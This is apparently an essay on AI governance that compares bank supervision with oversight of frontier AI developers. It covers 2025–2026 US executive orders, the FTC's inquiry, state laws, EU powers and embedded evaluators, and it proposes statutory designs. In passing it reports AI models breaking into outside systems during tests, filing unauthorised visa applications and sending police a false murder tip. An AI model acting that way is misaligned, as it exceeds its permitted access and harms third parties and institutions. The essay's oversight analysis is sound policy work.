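In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and narrowed its focus to national security and competitiveness, but its testing continued. That September, OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that the centre had found two security flaws in one of its AI agents, and that it had fixed them within one business day. This resembles a bank examination, except that OpenAI was free to ignore the findings.

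The voluntary agreements therefore outlasted the legal duty. They required little of the new administration, and the companies had their own reasons to want a government security test.

The centre itself has been less stable. In November 2026, an Associated Press investigation carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely models performed, and Congress began asking why in August.

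The White House has also taken a larger role in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. The centre publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

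### The change of direction in 2026

For most of 2025, the Trump administration concentrated on removing obstacles to AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies among the administration's achievements. But the fact sheet accompanied a new executive order, which *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats as a sharp break from the administration's earlier approach.

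Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a system for testing powerful models before their release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. It works as follows:

- Officials run a classified test of how well a model can hack computer systems.
- If the model is capable enough, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model".
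- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose partners who will get early access, in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, and Trump's order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. The designation depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the system.

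The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret in September. Bank supervisors, by contrast, publish their main standards. There are good reasons to hide the details of a hacking test, but they don't obviously apply to the terms on which companies hand over their models.

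The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the June order, objected to relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. A smaller step in July was more open. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. These grades do not cover how developers behave.

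### A pledge, then a demand

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

At the White House the same day, technology executives signed an accord in which developers promised to adopt internal controls, stress-test their systems and use independent evaluators. The accord is non-binding (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By early November the administration had not said how it would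 check whether companies kept their promises.

Within days, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The force soon had an incident to deal with, when Anthropic told the government that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder.

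On 9 October the force's leaders responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". They did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the companies but cited no statute. Less than 21 months earlier, Trump had revoked a Biden reporting duty that was based on a statute. Biden's duty covered training and safety tests, while Trump's covers incidents that have already happened.

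Companies may comply anyway, because they have reasons to avoid a fight with officials who can investigate them or buy their products.

| Federal step | Legal instrument | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs, 2023 | Executive order based on the Defense Production Act | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Voluntary agreements | They outlasted the change of president |
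| The testing centre, 2023 | Commerce Department decision | It survives under its third name, without a permanent director |
| Government access before release, June 2026 | Executive order and voluntary framework | The White House finalised the framework in August but kept it secret |
| Accord with developers, September 2026 | Non-binding pledge | The White House has announced no monitoring |
| Incident reporting, October 2026 | Statement by White House officials | The officials have announced no penalties |

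Congress has not passed a law requiring any of these steps, so the next president could end those that remain in the first week.

### Old consumer protection powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger legal tools, though Congress didn't design them for AI. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had reportedly received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

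The inquiry followed a series of serious incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

The law bars "unfair or deceptive" practices. If a developer promised customers that it would keep its test models off the internet and then failed to, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This test is harder to apply to a break-in, because the victim may never have been the developer's customer.

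The FTC had already used these powers on OpenAI in July 2023, when the agency had a Democratic chair. It demanded documents about data security and about false statements that ChatGPT generated about people. Appointees of both parties have therefore investigated the company under the same long-standing statute, which a president cannot revoke.

The FTC can still quickly change how it uses the statute. Its consent orders usually last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so a settlement with an AI developer could resemble supervision. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, a year after finalizing it, citing Trump's AI policy as one reason. The current chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove FTC commissioners at will.

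### State laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

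Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so it probably would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the visa applications.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives AI developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks. But the Act doesn't give the new office the powers of a bank examiner.

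Republicans in Washington have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Lawmakers were seeking support for similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding.

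The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its position. EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order. A federal agency can override state law, but only with authority from Congress, and Congress has passed no general law on AI developers.

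In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft House bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and put existing federal programmes into statute, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The 269-page draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, the closest thing in federal law to a bank examination. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

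The Democrats' midterm victory makes a broad federal override of state AI laws on Republican terms less likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to remain but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has more power over American AI developers than any US agency. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in Europe. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

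Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale in Europe but might have no authority over the tests in which the break-ins happened.

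European politics can change these powers, even though US elections don't. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

The arrangement that looks most like bank supervision is private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

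| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it | OpenAI agreed to it, within a set scope |
| What they can publish | Very little about any one bank | Their reports, with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require | Their reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
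| Power to order repairs | Yes | No | No |

The evaluators are in nearly the opposite position to bank examiners, and depend on publicity to get results. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Like the New York Fed examiners whom David Beim studied, METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines, but so far it has been willing to criticise. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

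A president can't dismiss these evaluators or change their instructions. But the companies could presumably end the arrangement, and the evaluators have no legal right to stay.

### Party, incidents or capabilities?

The change of party in the White House best explains the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Neither the technology nor its record of accidents had suddenly changed, but the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office.

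A change of administration can't explain the shifts in 2026, when the same president arranged government tests of AI models before release and then demanded incident reports. Growing AI capabilities are the most likely reason for the June order, because officials based its threshold on hacking ability and wrote it eight weeks before Anthropic began disclosing its models' break-ins. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the August framework came "weeks after rogue agents breached companies". But the order had already set a 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August, so the framework was due then regardless of the break-ins.

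Incidents explain the October demand much better, since officials issued it the day Anthropic contacted them. They probably also explain much of the FTC's inquiry. Bank supervision has likewise often tightened after crises.

The party in power may still affect the form of oversight. Trump's officials have kept nearly all oversight voluntary, as Vance said he preferred. But Biden's oversight of developers was also mostly voluntary, apart from the reporting duty, so the two administrations differ more in how they describe their legal powers than in the powers themselves.

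This account rests on little more than three years of events and one change of president. Capabilities and incidents both increased in 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. The bank record covers several changes of president, but no Democrat has yet inherited a Republican's system for overseeing AI developers. Nobody knows how long the strictness of late 2026 will last if the incidents stop.

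## What would keep supervision of AI developers steady across elections?

People who propose supervising AI developers usually explain what powers officials would need, but few discuss what happens when a new president wants those powers used differently. The history of bank supervision offers evidence on several design choices that could limit how much supervision changes from one president to the next, though some of them would also make mistakes harder to correct.

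### What the proposals borrow from banking

Peter Wills's proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* is the closest to the bank model. Like bank examiners, officials would have access to a company's private information and discretion over how to respond to it. Congress would ban companies from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

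Wills likes this approach because it gives officials the discretion to start gently and scale up quickly, but a new administration could use the same discretion to scale supervision down as fast. He lists capture by the industry, arbitrary decisions and a growing remit among the drawbacks, but not changes of government. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that because supervision gives officials so much discretion, governments should use it only where no other form of regulation can do the job.

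In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan apply to AI the idea of regulating a company because of what kind of company it is. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They think AI developers resemble banks in this respect. In their example, the law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They leave open what the company would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

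They do not discuss elections either, but they expect a threshold based on company size to need fewer updates than one based on computing power. Fewer updates would help, because each one gives a new administration a chance to loosen the law. But the $50 billion threshold for large banks was also based on company size, and Congress raised it after eight years.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) asks how detailed requirements should be in legislation, regulations and voluntary standards. It favours specific rules only where officials understand a risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it, and generally prefers broad principles elsewhere. One of its examples is US nuclear regulation, which began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s. None of its eight questions for policymakers concerns a change of government, but new leaders can reinterpret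 a broad principle more easily than a specific rule, as they have with "unsafe or unsound practice".

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body for AI developers similar to FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas expects any government supervisor to "track the party in power", so he relies on the private body's board for independence. The Trump administration has considered a plan of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order had not moved forward.

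### Duties in statute or in guidance

Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's supervision until 2017, thinks Congress may have found a way to restrain itself in the future. In normal times, voters and politicians want more lending and worry little about bank failures, but after a crisis they are furious that supervisors allowed it. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) suggests that Congress dealt with this conflict by giving the agencies broad powers, supervisory duties and their own sources of money. Tarullo calls this combination a "commitment device", though he doubts that it matters whether Congress planned it.

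The pressure he describes comes from both parties. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky commercial property lending. At a hearing that September, members of both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. A design that protected supervisors from only one party would therefore miss much of the problem.

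The history of bank supervision supports putting powers over AI developers in statute. The banking agencies' legal powers have survived every change of president since 2008, whereas Trump was able to end Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers on his first day back in office because it rested on an executive order.

But a supervisor with legal powers may not use them. Tarullo describes "stealth deregulation", in which agency leaders tell staff to be lenient or to demand more proof before acting. The rules stay the same and the public is not told. A statute for AI developers would therefore need to give the supervisor duties as well as powers, such as examining developers every year and issuing a written decision on each serious weakness.

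The law should also provide penalties of different sizes. In the nineteenth century, the OCC's main legal remedy was to close a bank, so it often tolerated breaches that did not deserve closure. Congress gave it the power to order banks to stop dangerous practices in 1966, and the power to impose fines in 1978. If an AI supervisor could only ban a model or do nothing, even strict leaders would often do nothing.

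Technical tests will need frequent revision, so they suit regulations better than a statute. New leaders can change a regulation without Congress, but they must first explain the change in public. Congress could also fund the supervisor from industry fees, so that the supervisor would not need money from each new Congress.

### One head or a board

A new president can redirect an agency with a single head, such as the OCC, within weeks. Boards with staggered terms normally change more slowly, especially when the terms are long. The Fed's 14-year terms let a president fill two of its seven seats in four years, whereas five-year terms would open five or six.

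After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of any new federal board that wrote binding rules for AI developers. Congress could give the job to the Fed, whose governors are still protected. But the Supreme Court has warned against giving the Fed powers that have little to do with monetary policy, and the Fed has no particular expertise in AI.

Thomas's private board would avoid the problem of dismissal. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber those from the industry by two or three. A candidate would need majority support from both groups.

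The government would still have a lot of influence. Private bodies cannot make binding rules without government approval, so an agency under the president would have to approve each rule. Thomas would also let that agency veto candidates for the board. Board members would serve five-year terms, so about four-fifths of the seats would come up during a single presidential term, and a determined administration could keep rejecting candidates until it got a board it liked. Thomas suggests limiting how far the agency could edit the rules, with review by the courts, but suggests no similar limit on vetoes.

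A private board also gives companies another way to weaken supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, draws on financial history to argue that such bodies can play only a narrow role. Evidence from bank supervision gives this argument some support. David Beim found that New York Fed examiners had deferred to banks even though the banks had no seats on any board that wrote the rules.

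Boards can also delay necessary action. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors lost months seeking agreement from one another. It might therefore be better to have a board approve standards and a single official act on them.

Congress could also try a narrower protection. Tarullo points out that the law already bars the Treasury Secretary from delaying the Comptroller's rules or intervening in the OCC's enforcement cases, even though the OCC is part of the Treasury. A similar law could bar White House staff from intervening in the cases of individual AI developers. It is doubtful whether such a law could bind the president, but it would give officials a reason to refuse requests from White House staff.

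### A written threshold for findings

In 2026 federal officials restricted some AI models without a published standard. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". Without a written threshold, officials can tighten or loosen supervision within weeks, even under the same president.

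The obvious model is the bank standard of 2026, but it would miss some of the most serious dangers.

#### Why a copy of the bank standard fails

Suppose a developer keeps a powerful model on a poorly protected computer system. An examiner estimates that there is a 1% chance each year that criminals will steal the model and use it to do $50 billion of damage to other people and companies. The expected cost is:

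0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year

If nobody fixes the weakness, the chance of at least one such theft within ten years is almost 10%.

A supervisor who copied the OCC and FDIC's definition of an unsafe practice could not act on a 1% chance of damage, because 1% is not "likely". Even likely damage would not qualify if the developer escaped liability, because its own finances would not suffer material harm. The lower standard for a matter requiring attention (MRA) might cover a 1% chance, but it is also limited to harm to the company or to the deposit insurance fund, and AI developers have no such fund.

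The developer may have no financial reason to fix the problem on its own. Suppose the expected damage is $500 million a year, and better security would prevent all of it for $60 million a year. Society would gain much more than the security costs. But if the developer expects to pay for only 5% of any damage, better security would save it just $25 million a year, leaving it $35 million a year worse off.

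#### A threshold that would catch it

A better threshold would count harm to outsiders and consider probability and size together. Congress could write something like this:

> The supervisor must issue a binding finding if a weakness in a developer's models, security or controls creates expected harm of at least $100 million a year to people outside the company, whether or not the developer would be liable. The estimate must describe how the harm could happen and rest on tests, past incidents or expert analysis. If the harm could be severe but there is too little evidence to estimate it, the supervisor must order the developer to gather more.

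The $100 million figure is only an illustration. The table applies it to four weaknesses.

| Weakness | Chance each year | Damage to outsiders | Expected harm a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected model | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million | Binding finding |
| Faulty control on an AI agent that runs power grids | 0.1% | $200 billion | $200 million | Binding finding |
| Errors in a customer service tool | 60% | $20 million | $12 million | Non-binding observation |
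| Model that nobody has tested for help with biological weapons | Unknown | Possibly very large | Unknown | Order to test |

The order to test deals with a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. If a law applies only after a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Under this threshold, a developer could not avoid the law by not looking.

The requirement for evidence also keeps the supervisor from acting on purely speculative risks. Someone could imagine a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $200 trillion catastrophe and calculate an expected loss of $200 million a year, but the supervisor could not issue a finding without evidence for how the catastrophe might happen.

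#### What discretion remains

Examiners would still have to estimate the probability. If a second examiner thought the chance of theft was 0.1%, the expected harm would fall to $50 million and the developer would avoid a binding finding. New leaders could tell staff to prefer low estimates without changing the law.

Even with a dollar limit on expected harm, officials would have other ways to be lenient or strict. Someone would have to decide how to count deaths and injuries in dollars. A lenient official could divide one bad security programme into ten small faults, each with an expected harm below the limit. The supervisor would also still choose the deadline for repairs and the penalty for missing it.

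Congress could make this discretion easier to see by requiring the supervisor to publish how it makes estimates and to add together weaknesses with a common cause. It could also require senior officials to give written reasons when they overrule an examiner's estimate. Tarullo suggests a similar record for banks, showing whether superiors approved, changed or rejected an examiner's conclusions. The record would let later investigators find out who made the decision, though it would not stop a determined leader.

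### Published counts of findings

Leniency is harder for outsiders to notice than harshness. A bank that thinks its examiners are too strict can complain to their superiors or to a member of Congress, but if examiners are too lenient, Tarullo notes, the public usually finds out only after something has gone wrong. Published counts could make leniency easier to notice.

The case for keeping findings secret is weaker for AI developers than for banks, because AI developers have no depositors who might start a run. Describing an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker, but publishing only the number of findings would reveal little. Because only a few companies would be under supervision, readers might guess which one had the most findings. That could embarrass the company, but it may also encourage it to make repairs.

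As with banks, the total alone would not be enough. If it fell from 40 findings one year to 15 the next, readers could judge the reason better if the supervisor also published:

- the hours that examiners spent at developers;
- the number of findings they closed, downgraded or left open past the deadline;
- the number of times that senior officials overruled them.

If hours stayed the same and overrulings did not rise, improvement would be a more plausible explanation. If hours fell by half, leniency would be more likely.

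Publication has limits. Tarullo argues that supervisors often fail because they do not see a problem, and a published count would leave out the problems they missed. He also thinks examiners might respond to publication by raising more of their concerns informally. An agency under pressure to look strict could issue many trivial findings, which would invite the same complaint about paperwork that banks have made.

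An independent review after each serious incident would help reveal what examiners missed. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the supervising agency's inspector general to examine how the agency supervised the bank. A law on AI developers could require a review after any incident that killed someone or caused more than a set amount of damage to outsiders. But the threat of a review is a weak incentive. Bank supervisors told Tarullo that a future failure usually seemed unlikely, while ignoring their leaders' priorities would damage their careers immediately.

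### Minimum staffing and examinations

The strongest evidence from bank supervision is about examiners' time. Thrifts in the Dallas district took more risk after most of their supervisors left, and extra examiner hours appear to make ordinary banks safer too. A legal minimum for those hours would therefore protect something known to matter.

The law sets a minimum frequency for bank examinations, and no recent administration has been able to remove it by memo. But an agency can comply without doing much. Many of the examinations in the Dallas district lasted less than a day. A law for AI developers should therefore set a minimum number of hours or staff for examinations, as well as a minimum frequency.

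A fixed minimum number of staff would become inadequate as the industry grew. Tarullo reports that the Fed's supervision staff rose from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022. The assets of the five largest bank holding companies grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. Congress could instead tie the minimum to developers' spending on research, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would already require the government to measure.

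A large staff also does not guarantee skill. Reviewers of the 2023 failures found that examiners at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature had too little relevant experience. Thomas puts the pay of good AI engineers at roughly $1 million a year, so the federal testing centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for about ten of them.

A detailed list of required examinations could also do harm. Tarullo describes how leaders who want strict supervision keep adding priorities until examiners spend all their time working through a checklist. Examiners then have little time or reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. Congress could reserve part of the minimum hours, perhaps a quarter, for subjects that examiners choose themselves.

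Tarullo thinks AI could eventually help bank supervisors with this problem. A model trained on confidential records would flag possible weaknesses, and examiners would record how they dealt with each one. Unlike an examiner, the model would have no career to protect. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same, but it would need a way to check the model for bias if the model came from a company it supervised.

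### State, foreign and private assessors

A second group of assessors can keep working when federal supervisors lose interest, and is most useful if the same election does not change both groups. California, New York and the European Commission each have some authority over the largest developers, and none of them answers to the US president.

State bank supervisors have not been a strong backup to federal supervisors. They were usually more lenient than federal examiners. Silicon Valley Bank had a state supervisor as well as the Fed, and neither made it fix its problems in time. Banks can also change their charter to get a different supervisor.

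AI developers would find it harder to choose a lenient state if the law applied wherever they sold their products. But California might hesitate to be strict with an industry that employs many of its residents, and Congress could override state law. A federal statute that expressly let states enforce the minimum requirements would be more secure than the present arrangement.

Private assessors are vulnerable in a different way, because a developer can end their access. Congress could require each large developer to accept an approved assessor for a fixed term and bar it from dismissing the assessor without good cause. The assessor could report serious weaknesses to state and federal officials at the same time, so that neither could ignore them without the other knowing.

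This would cost more, and several assessors might make conflicting demands. The second line could be much smaller than the first if it mainly checked a sample of the federal supervisor's work.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

The deposit insurance fund gives the government a direct financial reason to supervise banks. When a bank fails, the FDIC can calculate the cost to the fund, and officials have to explain it. Damage from AI could be spread across thousands of victims, with no agency responsible for adding it up. An AI supervisor would therefore face less pressure to stay strict between disasters.

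Supervisors would also have very few developers to oversee. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies work at the frontier, compared with more than 4,000 insured banks. This makes intensive supervision affordable. But researchers learned what bank supervision achieves by comparing hundreds of similar banks, and they could not do that with ten developers. Politics may also become more personal, because a president could help or punish a particular developer by changing the treatment of a tenth of the industry.

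Technology changes faster in AI than in most of banking. In September 2024, the governor of California vetoed a bill whose threshold was based partly on the computing power used to train a model. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which could improve its answers by using more computing power after training. A smaller version of o1 outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. An annual examination is reasonable for most banks, but at an AI developer it could miss several new models.

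Bank supervisors also have better measures than supervisors of AI developers would. Capital ratios are imperfect, but everyone can calculate them, and there is no agreed equivalent for the safety of an AI developer. Steven Koonin (2026) of the Hoover Institution adds that developers' activities are unusually hard to verify, which makes enforcement different than it was for earlier technologies with civilian and military uses.

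The lack of measures makes AI supervision more vulnerable to elections. Tarullo argues that capital and liquidity rules already reflect how much risk society will accept from banks, and that supervisors should stop banks from undermining those rules. AI developers face no comparable rules, so their supervisor would have to decide both how much risk is acceptable and whether each company stays within that limit, and each new group of leaders could decide differently.

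Finally, bank examiners have had more than 160 years to learn their job. Schuett and colleagues point out that even nuclear regulators began with an advantage, because the US military had developed the technology and the government knew more about it than the industry did. AI companies know more about their technology than the government does. Examiners of AI developers might need several years to become good at their work, so an early cut in staff could do lasting damage.

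### The case against stability

A stable standard can be a bad one. If Congress had fixed a computing threshold in law in 2023, developers might still be working around it. The dispute over bank paperwork shows that examiners can also spend years on the wrong things, and a new administration may be the first to correct their focus. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball likewise expects that society may need "an altogether different governance regime" once advanced AI is established.

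Stability can also weaken democratic control. People reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research or economic growth, and elections are the usual way to settle such questions. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that vague mandates after the 2008 crisis let the banking agencies take up new issues while avoiding scrutiny from Congress. "AI safety" could be stretched just as easily to cover new issues. Even Tarullo, who wants rigorous supervision, thinks that measures to restrain future politicians probably should not be guaranteed to succeed.

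Established companies may benefit too. The law might require safety teams, assessors and reports that a large developer can afford but a new rival cannot. Thomas warns that existing members of a private body would want to set the boundary of membership to their own advantage. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, so they will probably strongly influence any law. A high spending threshold reduces the advantage to established companies by exempting start-ups, though a company that grew past it would face all the costs at once.

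These are good reasons not to fix every detail in advance, but weaker reasons to leave everything to the next president, because that has its own drawbacks. In another paper, ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. If supervisors lose their access to developers, the next administration will also know less about the risks it wants to weigh.

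### A stable minimum with adjustable strictness

Congress could protect the supervisor's ability to find and report dangers while letting each administration decide, within limits, how hard to press developers. This would give supervision some stability without fixing how strict it is.

The protected minimum would include access to models, documents and staff, a yearly examination with enough people to carry it out, and a duty to act on the most serious weaknesses. It would also include published counts and independent reviews after serious incidents. Most of these measures help people discover whether a standard is too strict or too lenient, so they remain useful whoever wins an election.

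Congress could then let the supervisor set the threshold for findings within a range, say between $50 million and $200 million of expected harm a year, after public comment. The table shows what a strict and a lenient administration would do about three weaknesses under that rule.

| Expected harm a year | Strict setting ($50 million) | Lenient setting ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Observation | Observation |
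| $100 million | Binding finding | Observation |
| $500 million | Binding finding | Binding finding |

The election would change the result for the middle case but not for the poorly protected model. Congress could also require a review of the range every three years and let the supervisor revise its technical tests more often. The access powers and examination duties would continue in the meantime, so a deadlock in Congress would not end supervision.

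Officials could still manipulate their estimates, and Congress might choose the wrong range. But a president who wanted to ignore a $500 million danger would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or overrule the examiners in writing.
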